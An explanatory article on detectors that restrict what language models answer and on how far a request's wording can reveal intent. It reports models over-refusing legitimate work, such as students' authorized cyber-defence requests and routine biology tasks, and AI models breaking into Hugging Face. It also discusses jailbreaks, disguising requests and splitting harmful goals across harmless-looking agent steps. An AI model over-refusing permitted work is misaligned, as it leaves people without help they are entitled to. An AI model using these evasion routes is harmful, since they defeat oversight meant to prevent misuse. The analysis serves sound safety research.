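# Detectors that restrict what a language model answers, and how reliably they can judge intent

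## How a detector controls what a language model may answer

A company that offers a language model to the public can run a second program alongside it, called a detector, that scores what users ask and what the model answers for signs of misuse. The model whose answers are restricted is the guarded model. The detector only produces a score, so the operator must also set a threshold, the score above which the system steps in, and an action, such as refusing, cutting an answer short or passing the request to a weaker model. The detector, threshold and action together form a gate. Many researchers use the term "guardrail" instead. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to lower the risk.

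Gates of this kind grew out of content moderation. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described a filter that OpenAI built for its own production traffic, which scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The moderation tools of that period each applied one fixed policy and did not distinguish a user's words from a model's. Meta instead built a guard model by fine-tuning a language model to classify conversations. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) included the list of forbidden categories in the input, so that a developer could change it, and treated requests and answers as separate tasks. Anthropic's researchers then narrowed the target to catastrophic misuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), they built detectors against help with chemical,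 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered outsiders money to break them. By 2026 developers were relying on gates to release models they considered too capable to ship otherwise. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June of that year with a gate that blocked almost all biology requests because, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability, which requires stronger safeguards before release, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

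### One request through the gate

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the labels on cleaning products warn against mixing them. In the system that Sharma and colleagues built, the request first reaches an input classifier, a language model fine-tuned only to tell forbidden requests from permitted ones. The classifier scores the request, and the system blocks it if the score passes a threshold. The developers trained the classifiers from written lists of permitted and forbidden content. This request should go through because the permitted list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals. Purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden list.

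The guarded model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and an output classifier scores the unfinished answer after every token. The score after token *k* is *p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁ … *t*ₖ), the estimated probability that the full answer will be harmful (*y* = 1) given its first *k* tokens. The system stops the answer the first time this score exceeds the threshold. Chatbot users see the words as the model writes them, so a check that waited for the last token would either delay the whole answer or come after the user had seen it.

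The system cannot undo a stop, so whether it stops an answer depends on the highest score so far. An answer gets through only if its score stays under the threshold at every position, so a longer answer has more chances to be stopped.

The software around the detector can also fail. During Anthropic's trials, one participant appeared to have broken the system, but the cause was a deployment fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

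Later systems vary these parts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that produced it, because some answers look harmless without the question. Its first detector takes little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second one instead of refusing. Fable 5 sends flagged requests to a less capable model. A detector can also work on the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while generating an answer. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, sorts designs by whether they act before, during or after generation.

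### Refusal without a detector

Most chat models also decline harmful requests without a detector, because their developers train them to. In trained refusal, the same network determines whether to answer and generates the answer. The operator therefore has no separate score to log or threshold to adjust, and a wording that changes how the network interprets a request can change both whether it answers and what the answer contains.

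When a detector guards a language model, an attack must get past both. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector returns "allow" for whatever it inspects and the model still produces an answer that meets the attacker's harmful objective. The detector adds less protection when both often fail on the same input, and it adds none if it fails on every input where the model fails.

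In tests by Sharma and colleagues, adding classifiers greatly increased refusals. The model alone refused 14% of jailbreak attempts that the developers had held out of training, and the same model behind classifiers refused over 95%. Trained refusal has since become much stronger, at least by OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two companies' results directly would be misleading because they come from different prompts in different fields. The comparison between OpenAI's own models also needs care, because the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat past GPT models, so low scores for those earlier models are to be expected. OpenAI ran these tests with the production classifiers switched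 off to measure the trained layer alone.

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has used a training approach it calls "safe-completions", which aims at more than refusal. The matching measure in the Astra card is whether the model's response and actions stay within policy, so a careful partial answer can satisfy it as well as a refusal can.

A separate detector is practical because a developer can replace it quickly. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026, and the same month Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raised more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. Both companies also search past traffic for patterns of misuse. They can ban an account based on what they find, but they can't withhold an answer the user has already received.

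### Jailbreaks and dual-use requests

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards were meant to prevent. For example, a school quiz app built on a language model might be required not to reveal an answer until the pupil has tried the question. A pupil who finds a wording that makes the app print the capital of Mongolia before they have tried the question has jailbroken it. If the same wording works on nearly every question in the geography section, it is a universal jailbreak.

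Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because of the help an untrained attacker would need. Sharma and colleagues name three conditions for serious help: the information must be reliable, since a novice cannot check it; it must cover the great majority of the many steps in a complex process; and it must be detailed. A jailbreak that extracts one answer meets few of these conditions, but one that works across the whole field in effect removes the model's safeguards.

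Not all companies mean the same thing by "jailbreak". The Astra card defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get past the model's refusal training, and its figures cover only the model itself, not the guardrail around it. Wang and colleagues count an attack on a guarded system as successful only if it defeats both the model and the guardrail.

A dual-use request is a straightforward question whose answer can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Someone who says they forgot their suitcase combination and asks how to open it may be a traveller or a thief, and the same instructions would help either one. Biology has many such cases. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects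 against.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

The following table shows an invented detector at work on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| All requests | 190 | 9,910 | 10,100 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the detector catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The ten it misses are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 90 of 190, or about 47%. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, 100 of 10,100, or about 1%.

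Accuracy, the share of requests the detector sorts correctly, is a poor guide here. This detector gets 9,990 of 10,100 right (98.9%), but one that never flagged anything would get 10,000 right (99.0%). Markov and colleagues met the same problem when they audited their human labellers. Agreement could look arbitrarily high because almost every sample was harmless, so they drew audit samples from the flagged and high-scoring cases.

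Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the detector. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Real base rates can be far below 1%. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. If its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, the detector in the table would have a precision of about 3.5% at a base rate of 0.04%, so about 28 of every 29 people it flagged would have asked for nothing harmful.

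Operators often publish a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the detector flags, because they can measure it without knowing which requests were harmful. In the table, it is 1.9%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flags 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. When harm is this rare, nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate can be only slightly higher than the flag rate. But the flag rate does not measure recall, and a detector that flags almost nothing may be missing harmful requests.

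Attack success rate measures the whole system, including both the detector and the guarded model. If all 100 harmful requests in the table are attacks, ten get past the detector. If the guarded model then declines six of those, four end in a harmful answer, so the attack success rate is 4%. Wang and colleagues separately report the share of attacks that get past the detector as the "pass guardrail rate". A reader who confuses the two rates will wrongly attribute the guarded model's failures or refusals to the detector.

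### Purpose, subject and harm

Using the table requires knowing which requests are harmful, and that depends on what the detector is supposed to judge. It could judge what the user means to do with the answer, the subject of the request, or the harm the answer could do in anyone's hands. Someone who asks the question about cleaning products is probably being careful at home, but in rare cases a malicious user might ask it in exactly the same words. The subject is household chemistry, and the answer could do little harm because the warning is already on the label.

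Most deployed detectors called "intent" classifiers judge the subject or harm of a request. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, "user intent" means a category of request. According to Dong and colleagues, the software turns a message into a vector, finds the stored request types nearest to it, and has a language model choose one. A shopper who types that a kettle arrived broken might be assigned the intent "ask for a refund", whether the shopper is an honest customer or a fraudster.

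Llama Guard judges harm in requests and answers as separate tasks. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model replies that the user should steal one from a zoo. The correct label is "safe" for the request and "unsafe", under criminal planning, for the reply, and neither label depends on why the user wants a tiger.

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent sorts content about biological threats into weaponization, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use. The high-risk class covers any meaningful help with designing, modifying, propagating or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. Its definition can include work on vaccines and therapies, so a good purpose does not move a request out of the class. The weaponization class covers types of help that are unlikely to have any legitimate use, so purpose is only inferred from the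 type of help requested.

Fable 5's first biology gate tested almost only for the subject of a request. Anthropic draws a finer line in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. Users may find software vulnerabilities with the model but not develop exploits for them. Both tasks fall under the same subject, but they differ in the harm they could cause.

Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so its classifiers fire when someone asks for a safeguarded task or when the model produces a harmful output, regardless of the user's purpose. Developers do consider purpose when users reveal it. Llama Guard's self-harm guidelines cover people who express or imply that they intend to hurt themselves, and OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals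 the user's intention but the whole conversation can.

The choice also changes what counts as a mistake. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on out-of-scope content, and it places dual-use research biology in scope. Under that definition, the classifier is correct when it fires on a virologist's request for help with a vaccine. If the definition were based on purpose, the same event would count as one of the 100 false alarms in the table.

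## Whether intent can be read from a single request

A detector that judged purpose would have to infer it from the words of the request. To see how much the words can reveal, suppose that every user is either malicious or harmless. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that a malicious user's request is the text *x*, and *H*(*x*) the probability that a harmless user's request is. Bayes' theorem then gives

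odds of malice after reading *x* = odds of malice before reading *x* × *M*(*x*) / *H*(*x*).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more common the text is among malicious users than among harmless ones, and it is the only place where the text enters the calculation. The traveller and the thief who both say they forgot a suitcase combination can send exactly the same sentence. The ratio is then the same for both, so a detector that reads only the request must give them the same score. (A detector that adds randomness can score them differently, but only by luck.)

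*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies the formula to software that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote an essay. The problem has the same form, with one finished text and two possible sources. Schnell warns against reading a score of 98% as a 98% probability, because the probability also depends on the base rate of AI-written essays. The same warning applies to misuse detectors. If a developer calibrates one on a collection in which half the requests are malicious, a score of 98% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49. If only one real request in 10,000 is malicious, the odds that a request with this score is malicious are 49 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.5%.

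A detector can be certain of harmful intent only if no harmless person could send the same text, because the odds become infinite only when *H*(*x*) is zero. Few requests meet that condition, because novelists and safety testers also send alarming texts.

### The most a detector can catch

The same reasoning limits how well a detector can perform across all the requests it processes. The table below describes a hypothetical service where people ask only four questions, all about suitcases.

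| Request | Share of malicious users who send it | Share of harmless users who send it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How do I open my suitcase if I forgot the combination? | 50% | 50% |
| How does a combination lock work? | 20% | 30% |
| Which suitcase locks are hardest to open? | 10% | 20% |
| How do I open someone else's suitcase without them noticing? | 20% | 0% |

Statisticians measure the gap between two such columns with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

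TV(*M*, *H*) = ½ Σ |*M*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)|.

The distance here is half of 0 + 10 + 10 + 20 percentage points, or 0.2. It is 0 when both groups send each text equally often, and 1 when they have no text in common.

It also equals the largest gap between the two groups that any set of texts can produce. A detector in effect chooses a set of texts to flag. If "harmful" means "sent by a malicious user", its recall and false-positive rate are the shares of malicious and harmless requests that fall in the set. It follows that

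recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(*M*, *H*).

At a distance of 0.2, a detector with a false-positive rate of 10% can therefore catch at most 30% of malicious requests. In the table, flagging the last question catches 20% of the thieves and no harmless users. To catch more, the detector has to flag a question that harmless users ask at least as often as thieves do. The best choice is the first question, where flagging a random fifth of the people who ask it catches another 10% of the thieves, for a total of 30%, and also flags 10% of the harmless users.

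*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) includes a short proof of another form of the limit. The false-positive rate and the share of malicious requests missed must add up to at least 1 − TV, which is 0.8 in the example. The best possible rule reaches that minimum by flagging a text whenever *M*(*x*) is greater than *H*(*x*). *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), an early use of the limit for text detectors, derives an upper bound on AUROC from it. Here, AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious request above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. The upper bound is ½ + TV − TV²/2, or 0.68 when TV is 0.2.

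Better engineering still helps, because a real detector may fall well short of the ceiling on accuracy. But as Schnell explains, no algorithm can recover information that the text does not contain. Only new evidence, such as earlier messages or a verified identity, can raise the ceiling. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows how the distance between two distributions grows with several independent samples from the same source. A long request doesn't count as many samples, because its words depend on one another.

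The distance for real traffic is hard to measure because users may have reason to lie about their purpose. A classifier can supply a lower bound. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that if a classifier has accuracy *a* on equal numbers of each kind of text, the distance is at least 2*a* − 1. For example, 90% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.8. A classifier that does no better than chance gives no information about the distance, because a better one might succeed. The bound applies only to the texts in the test, so a detector that separates crude threats from recipe requests almost perfectly may still fail to separate attackers from security engineers.

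All this assumes a detector with unlimited computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different limit for detectors that run much faster than the model they guard. Under a cryptographic assumption, they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such detector can distinguish from innocent ones, even though the two kinds of prompt differ. They acknowledge that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way, and they prove only that such models can exist, not that deployed models resemble them.

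### What disguise costs a malicious user

Malicious users can change their column of the table by asking different questions. Suppose the thieves who ask about someone else's suitcase switch to the second and third questions, half to each. The two columns then match, the distance falls to zero, and no detector can do better than chance. But these thieves now get an explanation of how locks work or a list of strong ones instead of the instructions they wanted for opening a suitcase.

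These thieves would do better to switch to the first question. They would lose nothing by switching, because forgetful travellers need the same instructions. The total variation distance would stay at 0.2, since 70% of thieves and 50% of harmless users would now ask that question. But the most suspicious text would be only 1.4 times as common among thieves as among harmless users, so with a false-positive rate of 10% the detector could catch 14% of thieves, down from 30%. The total variation limit is an upper bound, and here the best detector falls well below it.

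How easily a malicious user can pass as a harmless one depends on whether harmless people ask for the same answer. If they do, the malicious user only needs to leave out the incriminating words. Otherwise, the user has to ask for something less useful, or split the request into ordinary-looking parts and do more of the work alone.

Claiming a good purpose is even easier. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two requests for the same actions that differ only in their opening words. Three frontier models refused one and complied with the other. If a sentence that anyone can type can change the decision, malicious users will soon learn to type it, and it will no longer be evidence of intent.

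Disguising a request more elaborately may make the answer less useful. Research on jailbreaks offers some evidence of this, although many jailbreaks do not imitate ordinary requests. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers set up models to refuse harmless, easily checked questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics, then attacked the models and checked whether the answers they obtained were correct. Attacks that got past the safeguards tended to make the answers less useful, a loss the paper calls the jailbreak tax.

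Jailbreaks appear to be degrading models' answers less than they used to. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five biology benchmarks, using five Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. More capable models lost less, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost very little under nearly all the attacks. The loss tended to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, and it looked substantial in a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent. The study covers one company's models and uses harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Even so, it gives developers good reason not to assume that a disguised request will get a poor answer.

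### Whether models use the intent that a request states

The formal limit applies when malicious and harmless users send the same texts, so it does not justify ignoring intent that a user has stated. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this easier case with 115 sets of matched prompts. Each set presents the same task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. A set about suitcases might have one user who forgot their combination, one who gives no reason and one who says the case is stolen. Each set also contains four paraphrases of the ambiguous prompt, for a total of 805 prompts.

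GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the three versions differed in purpose but not in task or level of detail. Four human annotators then reviewed the sets. The researchers gave the prompts to 20 models, with no separate detector, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers for harm and helpfulness.

Average scores over single prompts obscured many of the failures. When Uppaal and colleagues counted a set as safe only if the model answered all three versions safely, every model scored below its average. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 answered all three versions safely more often.

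For each ambiguous request, the researchers compared a model's answers to five paraphrases. On average, all five answers were safe in 53% of cases, all five were unsafe in 21%, and the answers were mixed in the remaining 25%. Rewording barely changed the information about the sender's purpose, so the formal limit cannot explain the mixed results. A better model could avoid these errors. The inconsistency also helps an attacker, who can keep rewording a request until one version works.

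A model can judge a request correctly and still answer it unsafely. Uppaal and colleagues took the ambiguous prompts that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model, without showing it its earlier answer, whether the right response was a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. Some models mostly chose a full answer, so they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had given unsafe detail when it answered the prompts. A separate detector might catch failures like GPT-5.4's, because it would only have to judge the request, without also answering it.

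The grading is least certain for ambiguous prompts, where it matters most. Four annotators scored answers to 120 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 3. The automated grader's scores for the ambiguous prompts differed from the human average by 0.78 points. A single annotator differed from the other three by 0.56. The prompts are also synthetic, and the malicious ones state their purpose openly, which a careful attacker would not do. The benchmark measures how well models respond to stated intent, so its scores probably overstate how well they handle users who hide theirs.

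### Training a classifier to name the intent

Most safety classifiers judge a request directly. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained classifiers to write down what the user was trying to achieve before deciding whether the request was harmful. They selected difficult prompts from an existing safety collection, keeping those that an earlier set of classifiers had given a 35% to 65% probability of harm. Annotators described the user's intent in one sentence and labelled each prompt safe or harmful, producing 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

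The best classifier was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and a reward reinforces the better ones. The researchers compared a reward that depended only on the format and the correct verdict with one that also depended on whether the stated intent matched the annotator's. Over five outside benchmarks, average F1 (a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall) was 0.818 with the first reward and 0.836 with the second. GPT-5.4, used as a classifier without further training, scored 0.815, and the best existing guard model scored 0.809.

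Rewarding an accurate statement of intent had a small and uneven effect. F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of innocent prompts, and from 0.685 to 0.743 on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot. It fell from 0.833 to 0.808 on AEGIS 2.0, a test across many safety categories. Both versions had to state the intent, so comparing them does not show what stating it adds.

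Another experiment in the paper better isolates the effect of stating the intent. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, with and without a statement of intent in that reasoning. Including the statement gave better results in 9 of 12 pairings of a larger and a smaller model.

Ferrao and colleagues examined the mistakes of a simpler classifier that had learned only to copy the annotations. On two of the three test sets, about two thirds of its mistakes were harmful prompts labelled safe, often because it had mistaken the prompt's cover story for the user's intent. It also labelled some harmless conversations harmful even though it had described the user's goal correctly, apparently because of alarming words. The three improved training methods corrected many of these errors, but about 30% remained under all three methods, and dual-use requests were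 prominent among them.

None of this removes the formal limit. The "true" intent in the dataset is an annotator's inference from the prompt, since nobody could ask the people who wrote the prompts what they intended. A classifier that matched the annotators perfectly would still be wrong whenever a prompt's writer had deceived them. The annotators also disagreed with one another about which prompts were safe or harmful. On prompts that more than one of them labelled, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their labels matched those in the original collection only 72% of the time.

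Such disagreement is expected on prompts chosen for their difficulty, and agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary traffic. People also disagree about what a model should do with ambiguous requests. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 people about seven everyday examples in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, and for each example some respondents favoured answering while others favoured refusing. A developer who trains a detector on human labels therefore has to decide whose judgement it should reproduce.

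### Refusals at a cyber-defence competition

In one study, the researchers knew the users' purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models. It examined 2,390 requests that students sent to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests served an authorized defence, so every refusal was a false positive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused because of their training, with no separate detector involved.

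The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate varied far more by task:

| Task | Refused |
| --- | --- |
| System hardening (making a system harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests that contained any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Some of this gap may come from differences in what the students were asking for. A classifier that used only attack-related words and claims of authorization predicted refusals barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt reached 0.827.

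Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how closely a request resembles harmful content and do not reason about intent. The first claim fits the data better than the second, because a model that reasoned carefully about intent would also have only the prompt to work from, so its refusals could be just as predictable from the text.

The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned the blue team (the defending side), the competition or some other sign of authorization, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers rewrote prompts to remove these signs, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall may be chance if the researchers reran only the refused prompts, since models sometimes answer on a second attempt. Requests with both an attack-related word and a claim of authorization had the highest refusal rate, 50%.

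Campbell and colleagues treat this as a failure, and for these students it was. But the likelihood ratio suggests a less damning explanation. If attackers claim authorization more often than defenders do, the claim is evidence of malice, even when an honest person makes it. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreak attempts. They want the system to verify authorization and pass the result to the model, which would give defenders evidence that an attacker could not simply type. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) also reports that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when students described damage already under way, but this advantage disappeared when the request also contained attack-related words or claims of authorization.

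These figures probably overstate the problem today, partly because all three models date from 2024. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they also counted answers that were too general to use. In a check of 200 responses, this method labelled 50% as refusals, while three human readers, by majority vote, labelled 35%. Because the competition dataset contains no malicious requests, it gives a false-positive rate but no recall, so it cannot show how much misuse the same caution prevented.

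The uneven refusal rates do illustrate a consequence of the total variation limit that an overall false-positive rate conceals. Harmless users differ, and some groups write much more like attackers than others. Garland shows that for any one group,

the group's false-positive rate ≥ recall − TV(the group's requests, malicious requests).

If a detector catches 80% of attackers, and the distance between security engineers' requests and attackers' requests is 0.3, it must flag at least 50% of the engineers' requests, however few it flags from everyone else. If an operator promises that no group will face a false-positive rate above 1%, and the closest group is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of attackers. Garland, writing about students whose essays resemble AI output, stresses that the real distances are unknown. The numbers here are also hypothetical, but the inequality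 holds for any values.

### When a gate can ignore purpose

There is a good reply to all of this: a gate may not need to know why someone wants an answer. Let *L* be the harm from answering a malicious user and *B* the loss from refusing a harmless one. Blocking does less damage than answering when

odds of malice > *B* / *L*.

If helping one attacker would do more than 1,000 times as much damage as turning away one legitimate user, it makes sense to block a request even when the odds of malice are only 1 to 1,000. The case for blocking is strongest when few legitimate users need the answer, because the request is then more likely to be malicious and refusing it harms fewer people.

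*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes a refusal policy that scores a request on how much it would contribute to an attack, how much damage the attack could do, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users are expected to ask for it, and how technically complex it is. None of the five scores depends on the user's account of their motives, so changing that account should not change the decision if the task stays the same.

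Intent is easiest to judge from a single request when the request is for detailed instructions for building a weapon capable of mass casualties. Very few people have a legitimate need to get these from a chatbot, and OpenAI's weaponization class already covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. Someone who disguises the request as a question an ordinary chemistry student might ask will not normally get a complete set of instructions. If the answer does contain the instructions, a detector can find them there. Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues reported a low flag rate for Anthropic's production system, which is consistent with ordinary users seldom needing what it blocks.

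The boundary is less clear for substances with everyday uses. In tests by Uppaal and colleagues, physical harm and weapons were among the categories where models were most consistently safe, and hazardous agents (poisons, toxic chemicals and biological agents) were among those where they were least so. Many people have innocent reasons to ask which household products react dangerously, but almost no one has an innocent reason to ask for a complete method of producing a nerve agent. A detector that covers only such complete methods doesn't need to assess the asker's purpose, while one that covers all toxic chemistry will often refuse people with ordinary reasons to ask.

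The reply fails for requests to find software flaws. Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it, so they need the same answer. Legitimate demand is also large, so *B* counts for many people and a refusal leaves some systems unprotected. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1 permits finding vulnerabilities but prohibits developing exploits, a step where fewer defenders need help. Some still do, because security testers write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. The rule also lets an attacker find the flaw with the model and write the exploit elsewhere.

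Virology has the same difficulty with more at stake. Vaccine researchers need much of the knowledge that an attacker could use. Because *L* could be enormous, a developer may still block nearly everything, as Anthropic did with its first biology gate on Fable 5. A gate this broad doesn't need to identify malicious users, but the developer has to accept that most of the people it turns away are doing legitimate work.

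*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent, using routine biology tasks and tasks with a concealed threat. The agents refused a significant share of the routine tasks and failed to recognize many of the threats. Refusals depended on a request's wording, so a flagged keyword could stop an ordinary task while a hazard inside a protein structure file went unnoticed. Agents that could reason about the biology sometimes found threats that simpler filters missed.

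A better detector might have avoided those failures, because the hazard was present in the material and the agents overlooked it. Better detection would not resolve the vaccine researcher's case, where the hazard is obvious but the work is legitimate. For such users, an operator has to check who is asking, limit the answer to safer details, or decide how much legitimate research it is willing to refuse.

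## Using conversation history, agent actions and verified identity

When a virologist and an attacker send a chatbot the same question about growing a virus, a detector needs evidence from outside the question to tell them apart. In the odds formula, such evidence is one more factor:

odds of malice = base odds × likelihood ratio of the text × likelihood ratio of the new evidence.

The last factor compares only people who sent the same text.

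Suppose 1 in every 100 people who ask for help testing a network's defences is an attacker, and they all use the same words, so the odds of malice are 1 to 99 for every request. The operator offers an identity check that half of the harmless users and 1% of the attackers pass. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 1/50, so the odds for those who pass fall to 1 to 4,950. If helping one attacker does 1,000 times as much damage as refusing one legitimate user, the operator should answer the people who passed and refuse the rest.

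Not having passed is much weaker evidence. It is true of 99% of the attackers and 50% of the harmless users, so it only roughly doubles the odds that a user is an attacker, to about 1 to 50. About 98% of the people the operator refuses are therefore harmless.

How much weight a piece of evidence deserves depends largely on who could have faked it.

| Evidence | What it can add | Who controls it |
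| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier messages | A purpose the user stated before, or the other parts of a request split over several messages | The user, who writes them and can start a new conversation |
| An agent's tool calls | What the model is actually doing, step by step | The model makes the calls, but the user often controls the files and systems involved |
| Account history | Patterns over many conversations | The operator keeps the record, but the user produces the behaviour |
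| Verified identity | A person or organization that the operator can hold responsible | Partly an outside body, such as the government that issued a passport |

### Earlier messages

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company's classifiers for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A detector with this much context can recognize a request that a user has split over several messages, but it can also block a request because of material that the user didn't write. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's security team asked Claude models to analyse the attack logs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the requests were blocked because the logs contained live attack commands.

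Users also control much of the conversation. When a classifier has moved a conversation to a weaker model, the user can switch back, but the classifier may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic notes that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. Editing lets users fix an innocent question they phrased badly, but also lets them remove an incriminating remark.

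Earlier messages are better evidence of harmful intent than of harmless intent. Few harmless people would say they had stolen a suitcase before asking how to open it, but thieves and travellers both have reason to say the suitcase is theirs.

### Harmless-looking steps in agent tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or command line. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 tasks that lead an agent to do harm through steps resembling ordinary debugging, testing or maintenance. They ran more than 8,000 candidate tasks in isolated environments and used language models and human reviewers to select the final set.

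The researchers gave four guard models the instructions for each task, starting with the first step alone and then adding later steps. The table below shows the share of tasks each guard flagged as unsafe. Every task is harmful, so these figures are recall.

| Guard model | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
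| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

More context helped every guard, but even the best one missed almost three quarters of the tasks when given all the steps. Of the 1,296 tasks with at least four steps, Llama Guard flagged 35% when given four. A larger model did not help. The biggest and smallest versions of Qwen3Guard finished within half a percentage point of each other. Feng and colleagues suspect that the guards are limited by their training data.

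That explanation is plausible, so splitting up the tasks may not account for all of the failures. One of the ten attack strategies in the benchmark states the harmful goal openly, and a guard designed for chat may miss even an undisguised dangerous computer command. The benchmark also has no matching set of harmless tasks, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms would come with the 27%.

The guards read only the instructions, but another part of the experiment examined what agents did with them. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, assessed from the record of each run whether the agent had caused harm. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the agent's model, the judge found harm in 23% to 34% of runs after the first step, depending on the software that connected the model to its tools. After three steps, it found harm in 45% to 68%. The judge had access to the attacker's goal, which a real monitor would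 not have, so its results can't be compared directly with the guards'. But they show that much of the harm appeared only in later steps.

### Adding up evidence over a task

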